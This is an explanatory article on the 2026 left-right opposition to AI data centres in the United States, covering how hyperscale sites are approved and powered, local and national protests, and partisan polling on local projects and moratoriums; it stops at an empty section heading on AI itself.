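# The left-right alliance against AI data centres and Big Tech in the United States, 2026

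## What is an AI data centre, and who decides where one is built?

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data or run software for people elsewhere. The United States had about 4,080 of them in late 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. Few drew much attention until technology companies began building far larger ones for artificial intelligence (AI). During 2026, both conservative farmers and left-leaning environmental groups opposed these projects, and candidates of both main parties campaigned on the issue in the November midterm elections.

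### Why AI needs bigger buildings

When someone asks a chatbot a question or opens a bank's app, their phone sends a request over the internet to a server, which does most of the work and sends back the answer. A server is a computer without a screen that sits in a rack with many others in a data centre. Some companies own a data centre for their own use, while others rent space in a shared one. The largest centres mostly serve a handful of companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the core of Big Tech. The industry calls these centres "hyperscale". By the industry definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a hyperscale centre has at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet of floor, and can draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity.

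AI increased the demand for power because its chips use more electricity than ordinary processors. In early 2025 an ordinary server processor drew 150 to 350 watts, while an advanced graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work, drew up to 700. AI chips also spend little time idle. In one test cited by the Congressional Research Service, eight of them ran at an average of 93% of capacity during eight hours of training a model (adjusting it against large quantities of data until its predictions improve). Engineers split the training of a leading model among many thousands of chips, which work best close together because they must constantly exchange results. The electricity they use turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) reports that about half of a data centre's consumption goes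 to the computing equipment and roughly another 40% to cooling.

Nationally, data centres still use a modest share of electricity, but that share is growing fast. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the federal research centre Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030. It bases these estimates on the number of chips that manufacturers expect to ship and the power each one draws. The 2030 estimate ranges from 9.5% to 15.3%, partly because nobody knows how busy the servers that answer users' questions will be.

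### What a gigawatt means

A watt measures the rate at which something uses electricity. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. In November 2026, the largest AI data centre running in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts.

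The average American home used 865 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. A month has about 730 hours, so the average draw is a little under 1.2 kilowatts. Dividing one figure by the other gives roughly 875,000 homes. The whole city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts.

This figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images and permit documents, expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range here of about 625,000 to 1.2 million homes. The figure excludes cooling, which would add perhaps a fifth at a modern site of this kind, and is based on the computers running at full capacity, which they do not always do.

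Developers are planning much larger sites. The same group projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus. At full power, the campus would use as much electricity as more than eight million homes. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

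### What a site needs

A large AI campus needs hundreds of acres, preferably flat and with few owners, which has pushed developers out of the suburbs and into farming country. It also needs fibre-optic cable to carry data in and out, and a way to cool the equipment. Cooling systems can blow chilled air, circulate chilled water, or let water evaporate. Evaporation removes heat faster but uses up the water.

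An AI data centre needs electricity above all. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, expects new data centre capacity in states that have had little, such as Indiana, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, and takes this as a sign that developers now put access to power and land first. Developers usually buy electricity from the local utility, which in most places has a legal monopoly on delivering it. The grid has power to spare for most hours of the year, but it can run short on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. A utility that foresees such a shortage can make a new customer wait for new lines or power plants. Associated General Contractors' *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a construction industry guide, allows 24 to 60 months or more for the utility's studies, contracts and building work. By contrast, the largest AI centres go from empty land to operation in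 under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

This mismatch explains why some developers plan their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which about a quarter of planned capacity would rely on such plants, though only 2 gigawatts of this power was running by mid-2026.

### Who approves it

No single official can approve a data centre. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists nine kinds of state and local body that may be involved, several of them at the same time. Names and rules vary by state, but most large projects go through roughly these steps.

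| Step | Who decides | Where residents can object |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Landowner and developer | Nowhere: it is a private contract |
| Rezoning | Township board, city council or county board | Public hearing before the vote; sometimes a court afterwards |
| Utility agreement | The utility and, for many very large customers, the state utility commission | Written comments; a formal hearing if the commission opens one |
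| Water and air permits | State agencies, sometimes with a federal one | Comment or protest periods of a few weeks |
| Tax deal | City or county for property tax; state legislature for sales tax | Council or county meetings; state elections |

Saline Township, a Michigan community of 2,277 people, went through nearly all of this in a few months. The developer Related Digital wanted 575 acres of farmland there for a $7 billion, 1.4-gigawatt data centre to serve OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

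**Land.** A developer often begins by paying a landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land at an agreed price by a certain date. It completes the purchase only if the approvals come through. Neighbours may know nothing about the deal, sometimes because everyone involved has signed a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal the details. The option also gives some local people a stake in the outcome. In Saline, the landowners who had planned to sell later joined the developer's lawsuit against their own township (The Livingston Post, *After initial rejection, Saline Township Board agrees to data center*, 2025).

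**Rezoning.** Local zoning rules say what an owner may build where, and a data centre on farmland usually needs a change to them. Elected local politicians have the most freedom to refuse a project at this stage. Saline's board refused by four votes to one in September 2025. Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", meaning that the township had unlawfully shut out a legitimate use of land. The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win. After meeting in private for two hours, the board voted four to one to settle, Inside Climate News reported. The settlement, which a judge approved in October, let the project go ahead in return for payments that included $8 million for fire services and $4 million for preserving farmland, according to Planet Detroit (2025). A neighbour who lived 256 yards from the site then asked the court to undo the deal, arguing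 that the board had not voted in public. The township replied that the vote had been public and blamed a clerical error in the record.

A refusal, then, can last about a month. In some places residents can't get even a temporary refusal, because the existing rules already allow data centres on the site. In Utah, a project that complies with the zoning generally goes through an administrative review, and state law doesn't require a hearing for it. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* therefore urges local governments to ban data centres except by individual permit, as Chandler, Arizona, does, so that officials can attach conditions or say no. Where a project needs rezoning, the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for it, plus further months for site plans and building permits.

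**The utility agreement.** The developer next settles how much power it will get, when, and on what terms. States regulate most utilities through a commission, which may have to approve a contract of this size. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy asked the commission to approve its contracts for the Saline data centre "ex parte", meaning without a contested case, the court-like procedure in which outside parties can bring evidence and question witnesses. The public could still comment, and did so more than 5,500 times, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025). *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025) reported that over 800 people attended an online hearing. The commission approved the contracts, with conditions, on 18 December 2025. The attorney general, Dana Nessel, was still pressing for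 a contested case in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan AG keeps pressure on MPSC over its approval* (2026). Utah's law doesn't even require public notice or a comment period for an individual large-power contract.

**Water and air permits.** State agencies handle most of these, often applying federal law on behalf of the federal government. Which permits a project needs depends on its design. Backup diesel generators or a gas plant may require an air permit, and in Utah the public then has at least 30 days to comment on the draft. If a developer there wants its own water right, the public has 20 days to protest, but a developer that buys from an existing water supplier usually avoids that review. Work in streams or wetlands can also involve the US Army Corps of Engineers. In Saline, the state held its online hearing on wetlands, streams and floodplain on the same day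 the utility commission approved the power contracts. In Minnesota, by contrast, no agency may issue a permit until environmental review is complete, according to the state's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*.

Objections at this stage must concern what the permit covers. An agency reviewing exhaust fumes cannot refuse a project because the neighbours distrust the company. Opponents can also challenge a permit if the agency missed a required procedure. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has challenged well permits for a $165 billion complex, arguing that the state ignored its own public notice rules.

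**The tax deal.** A city or county can waive property tax through a tax abatement. New Albany, Ohio, gave one data centre a 100% abatement for 15 years in exchange for community benefits, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet 3* (2025). Residents can speak against an abatement at the meeting where officials vote on it. State sales tax exemptions generally come from a law that covers every qualifying project, so there may be no local vote to contest. Gander Newsroom (2025) reported that Michigan's governor's office named the state's tax incentives among the reasons for choosing the Saline site.

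The federal government plays a smaller part in deciding where data centres are built than the national debate might suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that a data centre typically falls under state and local control because it occupies one compact site. The federal government decides when the site is on federal land or needs a particular federal permit. Through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, it also sets rules for wholesale power markets and for transmission lines between states. President Trump, a strong supporter of the industry, ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up their permits, but the order gives him no say in local decisions.

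### How much companies are building

Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centres in 2026, the Associated Press reported (Levy, 2026). The companies' published forecasts cover all capital spending, including spending in other countries and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses, so the amount for US data centres is probably somewhat lower. By late October the forecasts were about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta (EconoTimes, 2026). The same four companies spent $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

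For comparison, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) put the combined expected capital spending of the big US carmakers, construction-equipment firms, defence contractors and ExxonMobil at $180 billion.

Companies announce more data centre capacity than they build. Lawson and colleagues note that the bank Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two to open on time. A town facing a proposal therefore cannot be sure that the data centre will be built, or that it will reach the advertised size.

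### From zoning boards to national politics, 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2024, Levy writes, "few people had even heard of a data center". ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off the demand for computing power, but disputes over data centres were still local. That year voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out the town council after it approved an Amazon data centre. In November 2025 Democrats took two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points, in races mainly about electricity bills. The issue then quickly reached Washington. In March 2026 Trump announced a pledge, with no means of enforcement, under which technology companies would pay for the power they need. By April Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide moratorium, a temporary halt to new construction. New York's Democratic governor paused state environmental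 permits for large centres in July, and in August the Republican governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited the projects waiting to join the grid. Shared grids probably help to explain the speed, because anyone with an electricity bill can worry about who pays for a new power line, while a zoning dispute matters mainly to the neighbours.

Local boards still often make the decision. SpaceX has proposed a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which Elon Musk named Colossus 3 on 27 November 2026. The company has asked for up to 6 gigawatts of power, about as much as five million homes use on average. The county is due to vote on 9 December, and the state's attorney general has asked it to wait, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

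## Who joined forces against data centres in 2026?

In October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, foreign newspapers were describing a revolt against data centres that crossed American party lines. On 7 October, Combs (2026) wrote in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National* that technology executives were increasingly agitating American voters (*Will Trump's data centre reckoning boost Democrats in the midterms?*). On 12 October, Ruf (2026) reported in the Swiss newspaper *Südostschweiz* that Trump's own supporters were protesting against his AI boom, and that resistance to large data centres was dominating the campaign even in Republican strongholds (*Mitten im Wahlkampf*). On 15 October, Moll and Mai (2026), writing for the Berlin daily *taz* from places including Ashburn, Virginia, outside Washington, found that the protests were becoming an important campaign issue (*Protest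 gegen Rechenzentren in den USA*).

American magazines on the left went further. Heffernan (2026), in *Trump? Diesel? ICE? Corruption? All of Those. But Mostly—Data Centers*, ranked data centres first among voters' grievances. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argued in *The Nation* that the issue could widen the Democrats' support by uniting Republican and Democratic communities, rural and urban. The television channel MS NOW was more cautious, reporting that data centres and AI might not rank among voters' top concerns (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Environmental Group Bet on Data Center Backlash*).

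These reports are better evidence of a shared dislike than of an alliance. For instance, the photograph above Ruf's article about Trump supporters shows a rally in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that environmental groups organised. People can oppose the same data centre without working together, so whether each case counts as an alliance depends on whether left and right shared meetings, money or leaders.

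### Murdock, Nebraska

In the summer of 2026, people filled the firehouse in Murdock, a village of about 275 people in eastern Nebraska, to argue about data centres. Conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, opposed them, while labour leaders supported them. Weissert and Montoya Bryan (2026), in *Polarized America united around one issue*, described the scene for the Associated Press as an example of an unlikely coalition.

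Nobody had announced a data centre nearby, but two companies had an interest in land along Highway 75, within reach of Omaha, Lincoln and the Missouri River. The energy company Tenaska was considering options on more than 1,300 acres. Activists feared its project would lead to a data centre with its own gas-fired power plant. Tenaska said only that it was studying power generation for large customers, which might or might not be data centres. CyrusOne, a data centre operator, controlled nearly 400 acres outside Plattsmouth but had built nothing there.

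The farmers had mixed feelings, and some landowners had already sold. Local land typically sold for $10,000 an acre, residents said, and developers sometimes offered $40,000. These offers were more tempting because diesel had become more expensive and Trump's tariff dispute with China had cut soybean exports. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer, feared for the country's food supply because of the amount of land disappearing each year, but admitted that $40,000 an acre "would be hard to turn down".

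Mike Gage, who leads the Nebraska AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions, took the other side. He worried about AI replacing workers but wanted the construction jobs and the permanent jobs that would follow, and pointed to a decades-old data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, that still employs about 60 people. Unions usually support Democrats, so the dispute split the left while allying part of it with the right. Chris Backemeyer, the local Democratic candidate for Congress, worried that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would host America's data centres if America didn't.

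Cass County, which includes Murdock, approved a 12-month moratorium on data centre development. The summary of ABC News' *In a divided America, left and right unite* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, overstated the result by referring to "now-paused plans for two potential data centers". Weissert and Montoya Bryan wrote only that the moratorium "might freeze" Tenaska's plans, and CyrusOne had no announced project to pause. A developer in the early stages may lose little, because very large customers often wait more than 12 months for a grid connection anyway.

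In Murdock, people on the left and right attended the same meeting and took the same side. Weissert and Montoya Bryan describe no joint organisation, common fund or shared leader. The allies' positions also differed. Ken Winston, the Sierra Club chapter's attorney, accepted that data centres are "going to happen somewhere" and wanted communities to have the right to refuse them, while Stroy was concerned about the farmland itself.

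### Other places where farmers and environmentalists met, or didn't

Levy found that conservative ranching and farming communities in other rural areas were also united with left-leaning environmental groups by worries about drought, pollution where food is grown and shrinking farmland. How closely they worked together varied a good deal.

In southern New Mexico, opponents of Project Jupiter, the $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI, seem to have worked mostly separately. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer whose family grows pecans, ran for the Doña Ana County Commission as a Republican, partly because of the project. The Center for Biological Diversity took its complaint about the well permits to the state's Supreme Court, which in August stopped the use of water from a new well until it could settle the case. What contact there was between left and right came through individuals.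 Barncastle Salopek reported frequent calls from worried farmers, ranchers and business owners across the political spectrum, some of them in other states.

In Texas, left and right made much the same complaint without any contact with each other. At a meeting in Tyler, a conservative town in the east of the state, residents complained that they had to live in a "gas cloud" so that data centres could have electricity. Kardal Coleman, who chairs the Democratic Party in Dallas County, complained about polluted air in an email to supporters.

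Chow and Booth (2026) reported in *The People vs. AI*, a *TIME* article, that nearly 200 activists, including Republicans and Democrats, gathered in Virginia to voice their fears about data centres and the corporate greed they believed was behind them. Virginia has had large data centres for longer than most states, which may have given neighbours of different politics more time to join forces.

### HumansFirst and the July protests

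Conservatives also organised a national protest. In June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that HumansFirst, a group campaigning for an "America First" AI policy, was planning a day of protest for 18 July. Its co-founder and chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began protesting against taxes and government spending in 2009. She also helped organise the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. TechRadar's *US Conservatives organize ‘Nationwide Day of Protest’* reported that HumansFirst wanted to give grassroots Americans a voice in data centre policy, and that the growing opposition was bipartisan.

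Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states that day, according to a Reuters report published in The Daily Signal, *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. HumansFirst called the construction boom "unaccountable" and an infringement of liberty. A young man in Fredericksburg, Virginia, carried a sign about thriving on water rather than data, and a small group in Atlanta complained that Georgia had never voted for hyperscale centres.

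Turnout is much less certain. Chris Barron, who handled press relations for HumansFirst, had no national or city figures available but said the organisers were "thrilled with the turnout". Local organisers told Reuters that fewer people than they expected had come in Atlanta and some rural areas. In The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*, Heffernan described seeing dozens of protesters outside the borough hall in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in heavy rain and smoke from Canadian wildfires. If the other 141 protests were about that size, the national total was several thousand, which would be small for a national day of protest. But the bad weather makes Kenilworth a poor basis for an estimate. The figure of 142 protests is better evidence that HumansFirst could find local organisers almost everywhere, from Alaska to Texas, than that it could attract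 large numbers of protesters.

The crowd in Kenilworth was not obviously conservative either. A *New York Post* writer who thinks people exaggerate the dangers of AI saw "mostly lefties". Heffernan was less sure, and thought the protest recalled both the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street, the left-wing movement against banks and inequality that began in 2011. In at least this one town, people from the left apparently joined a protest that a conservative group had called. But the two sides disagreed on policy, as most of the left-wing groups wanted moratoriums like New York's and Kremer opposed them.

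Kremer accused Republicans of giving Big Tech a "free pass", and others on the right blamed Trump directly. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman from Georgia and once a close Trump ally, wrote that MAGA, Trump's movement, now meant "mass data centers, flock cameras and the surveillance state", as NOTUS's *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* reported. Flock cameras read car number plates, mainly for the police. *Data Centers Become a Midterm Liability as Trump Keeps Pushing Them* (Kyrylenko, 2026) criticised Trump for treating the opposition as a public relations problem. It appeared in *The New American*, the magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation founded in 1958. Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, ran for Congress on a promise to halt data centre construction and told Silicon Valley to build its "liberal empire"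 elsewhere.

Greene, Kyrylenko and Gray were speaking mainly to other conservatives. They shared a target with the left, but Gray's advertisement portrays the technology companies as part of the left, which is unlikely to encourage left-wing protesters to join in.

### Environmental groups, socialists and anarchists

On the left, national environmental groups did much of the organising. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns on food, water and climate, held a rally at the Pennsylvania Capitol in Harrisburg on 23 June. *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026) puts attendance at just over 180 in its headline and at "hundreds" in its opening line. The protesters supported a bill from Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator, for a three-year moratorium. Food & Water Watch called the bill bipartisan. If that is right, politicians from both parties put their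 names to it, which is a more formal kind of cooperation than gathering in the same room in Murdock.

The same organisation has a political arm, Food & Water Action, that endorses candidates. In August its writer DiFelice (2026) wrote in *How the Data Center Resistance Is Shaping the Midterms* that opponents of data centres were winning primaries while supporters were losing office. The MS NOW report that Goddard quoted described an environmental group that was counting on the backlash to draw voters to Democratic candidates. A group that spends for that purpose is using a grievance that Republicans share, but it isn't funding them. This is almost the only direct evidence on money in these cases, and it suggests that the two camps kept their money separate.

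Climate activists planned rallies outside the offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google as part of a series of events in New York from 19 to 24 September, according to the programme, *Unplug AI Week of Action*. A former technology worker, a member of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and the writer Bill McKibben were due to speak at Amazon's building. The protest at Google was to be "family-friendly" and in favour of halting data centre construction and the use of AI in schools. Organisers also offered a training session on confronting politicians and executives in public. Many Trump voters could have agreed with the complaints about electricity bills and water. They would have found it harder to join the rally at OpenAI, which was also against the company's "support for authoritarian leaders" and a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, one of its executives, to Trump's super PAC, a campaign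 group that may raise and spend unlimited sums.

Further left, several writers welcomed conservatives' involvement. In June, Messersmith-Glavin's *Everybody Hates Data Centers* (2026), in the left-wing outlet *Truthout*, described anarchists, union activists, Indigenous organisers and disgruntled Trump supporters as "side by side in the fight". The organisations involved included Honor the Earth, an Indigenous activist group, and the Graduate Employees' Organization at the University of Michigan, a union whose slogan was "AI is not inevitable". In September, Kolhatkar's *Fight to stop data centers unites Americans* (2026) made a similar case in the socialist *People's World*, and In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI* described Americans "from all stripes" demanding that politicians drop Big Tech.

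These authors wanted such an alliance to exist, so their headlines deserve some caution. Messersmith-Glavin makes the more modest and more persuasive observation that white people in rural areas, some of whom had voted for Trump, were going door to door because of electricity costs and water shortages. That could be true even if the two groups never canvassed the same homes.

Many opponents belonged to none of these national organisations. In April, OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026) reported a study that found more than 360,000 people across 37 states in groups opposing hyperscale data centres. Membership had quadrupled since December 2025, and more than one new group was forming every day. Members lived in both Republican and Democratic states, and over 100,000 were in swing states. However, people in Republican states aren't necessarily Republicans, and joining a group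 can take much less effort than going to a zoning hearing. By August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) was describing scattered local objections that had begun to grow into "a national cross-partisan movement".

### The October protests

Activists in Canada and the United States called another day of protest for Saturday 3 October. The Vancouver organisers billed it as an international day of protest against AI itself, in a notice reproduced in Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*. They planned speeches by candidates for city office and a march to the Vancouver Art Gallery. In Regina, Saskatchewan, people marched against a hyperscale data centre already under construction. Chiong (2026), in *Community rallies against the AI data centre*, reported that demonstrations also took place in American cities, but their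 number and size are unclear. The October protest was separate from the similarly named HumansFirst protest in July.

The American protests that weekend are easier to trace in Washington State, where Washington AI Resistance and its allies held a day of action on Sunday 4 October. They had planned more than 20 events, four of them in Seattle, according to KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026). They wanted the state to pause data centre construction until it had rules covering the effects on residents, communities and the environment. Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026) later confirmed that communities across the state had taken part, including Wenatchee, Walla Walla and Moses Lake, in the more conservative country east of the Cascade mountains. The protest had therefore reached Republican areas, though the people who attended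 there may have been Democrats.

On Tuesday 6 October, protesters filled the Rotunda of the Pennsylvania Capitol in Harrisburg. They demanded a statewide moratorium on data centres from the legislature and the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro. Shapiro had welcomed the industry until 18 August, when he signed an order setting what he called "guard rails" for it. The legislature had not seriously discussed any important data centre bill since before 12 July.

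The rally's main organiser was the Better Path Coalition, which campaigns for renewable energy and public health. Its invitation, on its *NO DATA CENTERS* page, described opponents "from every walk of life and political stripe" and welcomed anyone against data centres. A September headline in *No Data Center Press Hits*, the organisers' list of news coverage, put the number of citizen and environmental groups behind the rally at more than 27.

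The speakers came from a narrower range than the invitation suggests. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Disgust, frustration, concern over data centers unleashed in Capitol* (2026) quoted five of them:

- Maya van Rossum, founder of Green Amendments for the Generations, which campaigns for environmental rights in state constitutions, said that developers were walking into communities and "declaring they have rights".
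- Stuart Day, a farmer from western Pennsylvania and a member of Ohio Valley Allies, called the construction boom an "economic colonization of rural America".
- Karen Feridun, the Better Path Coalition's co-founder, thought that Shapiro's guard rails came nowhere near the protection people needed.
- Teofilo Reyes of Make the Road Pennsylvania, an immigrants' rights group, objected to the federal government's use of software from the company Palantir in deciding whom to detain.
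- Kevin Long, a Presbyterian minister, reminded the crowd that religious teaching values wisdom above intelligence.

None of the five was speaking for a conservative organisation. The people at the firehouse in Murdock would probably have welcomed Day's complaint about rural America, but Reyes's would have divided them.

Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry newsletter, argued in *Same Antis, New Target* (2026) that the organisers and many of the participants had fought shale drilling, pipelines and gas-fired power plants in Pennsylvania for 15 years, and that their real aim was still to stop gas. The newsletter has an interest in the dispute, since data centres are becoming large customers for gas, but it is right about the organisers' past. The Better Path Coalition's website lists earlier campaigns on the health effects of fracking, on methane rules and against carbon capture. The newsletter's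 conclusion about motives is weaker, because someone who opposes gas plants has good reason to oppose a data centre that needs one. The organisers' history also doesn't establish the politics of everyone who joined them.

Pennsylvania's earlier protests had much the same leadership problem, if they aimed to attract conservatives. According to Smith, in *Pennsylvania groups rally in Harrisburg against data centers and deportation*, about 15 advocacy groups with some 150 people planned a rally in Harrisburg for 22 April against both data centres and deportations. A Republican farmer who opposed a data centre on the neighbouring field would also have had to put up with a protest against Trump's immigration policy. By October the invitation was much broader, but left and right still had a common target in Harrisburg more than a common leadership.

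Both camps directed much of their anger at politicians on their own side, which may help explain how both could grow without much coordination. Kremer and Greene attacked Republicans in Washington, while the speakers in Harrisburg repeatedly criticised a Democratic governor. The Altoona Mirror's *Protesters demand legislative action on data centers* (2026) reported that the organisers had prepared letters to officials for different groups of constituents, including artists, parents and health workers. The organisers hoped that writing one would encourage people to vote even if they were angry with both parties. Feridun worried that many saw no alternative on the ballot and "might stay home on Election Day".

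## How evenly is the opposition spread across the parties?

Opinion polls are a better guide to the public's politics than rallies and zoning hearings, because people choose to attend those. In most 2026 polls, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed a data centre near where they live. But Democrats were usually 10 to 20 points more opposed, and felt more strongly about it. Republicans were much more willing than Democrats to see data centres built somewhere else.

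Some published figures seem to contradict each other, often because some pollsters asked about a nearby data centre and others about data centres in general, a moratorium, or AI itself.

### A data centre nearby

The best-known figure comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, in which 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre and 27% favoured one. Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March and asked how they felt about "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Opposition was 75% among Democrats, 74% among independents and 63% among Republicans (Gallup, 2026). Each group had only a few hundred people, so the 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be off by several points either way. The gap in strong opposition was wider, with 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed.

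Gallup also asked, in similar words, about a local nuclear power plant. Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to oppose it, about the same gap as for data centres. But data centres are less popular overall, so most Republicans opposed them, while only 43% opposed the nuclear plant.

Later polls by other organisations found a similar pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, from 16 June to 19 July, and 61% opposed new data centres in their area (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). In April, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters online, and 65% opposed local data centres (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026).

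These totals depend heavily on whether a poll offers a neutral answer. In February and March, Annenberg found only 49% opposed, at about the time that Gallup found 71%. But Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and about 30% did. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's.

POLITICO's polls are the main exception to the finding that most Republicans are opposed. They are about a data centre within three miles of the respondent's home, and they too allow a middle answer. In July, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

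| Poll in 2026 | All opposed | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | 75% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research, April | 65% | 73–76% | 53–55% | about 20 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| POLITICO, July, in the Washington Examiner | 41% | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |

The progressive firm Blue Rose Research found the narrowest gap in a poll for the campaign group Climate Power (2026). In that poll, 55% of Harris voters and 48% of Trump voters opposed data centres near homes.

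### Data centres in general

In a Change Research poll, 53% of voters opposed building data centres across the United States, 65% opposed building them in their local area, and nearly 75% opposed building them on property near their homes. Around half of Republicans supported building them nationally, but more than half opposed it locally, so many probably wanted data centres in the country but not in their own area. Democrats were more consistent, since fewer than a quarter supported building them anywhere in the country.

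Two other polls found the same split. The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reported the newspaper's survey of likely voters with the New York Times and Siena University, conducted from 17 to 21 August. Six in ten did not want the United States to build AI data centres, but just over half of Republicans wanted it to. When YouGov asked for The Economist whether new data centres were good or bad for the country, "bad" led "good" by 46 points among Harris voters and by 10 among Trump voters, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that by late August 51% of Americans thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good, while nearly two-thirds opposed one locally.

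Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that only 8% of people who opposed a local data centre knew of one near their home, according to a May poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies. POLITICO's January poll found that 53% of people living within a mile of a data centre would support a new one, compared with 31% of those 20 or more miles away. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, suggested that city dwellers had grown used to them. The older buildings near cities are mostly much smaller than a new AI campus, though, and about a quarter of the respondents did not know what a data centre was or got its purpose wrong.

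### A moratorium

Majorities in both parties supported a halt to construction when pollsters asked about it on its own. Embold Research surveyed 4,118 registered voters from 15 to 28 May for Heatmap, a climate news site that also rates counties for the risk of local opposition. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans supported a nationwide halt, while 28% of Republicans opposed it. The gap was wider in Oregon, where 77% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans favoured a temporary block in a DHM Research poll (OPB, 2026).

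Support for a moratorium fell sharply when voters were offered an alternative. Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters in July for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% chose "clear rules" and 23% chose a moratorium. ARI wants rules of this kind, and the wording favoured them by promising transparency, community input and protection from higher bills while allowing "responsible" data centres. Even so, the drop from a majority to 23% is large, and it suggests that a moratorium is a second choice for many people. In another Morning Consult poll, which asked more simply whether to stop building or continue, 45% chose stopping and 38% chose continuing, with both parties leaning towards a stop, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

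Wanting a pause is also different from opposing a local project. In the Milltown poll, 49% supported a moratorium, but only 34% opposed a data centre near home and 38% would have supported one. At least 15% of respondents therefore wanted a pause without objecting to a data centre nearby. Some people may not have thought the policy through. Researchers at Caltech found respondents who did not realise that a state or national ban would also stop a project in their own county. In July, most voters in Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* opposed a data centre nearby but didn't want Congress to get involved, which is hard to reconcile with Heatmap's majority for a national halt.

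### AI itself

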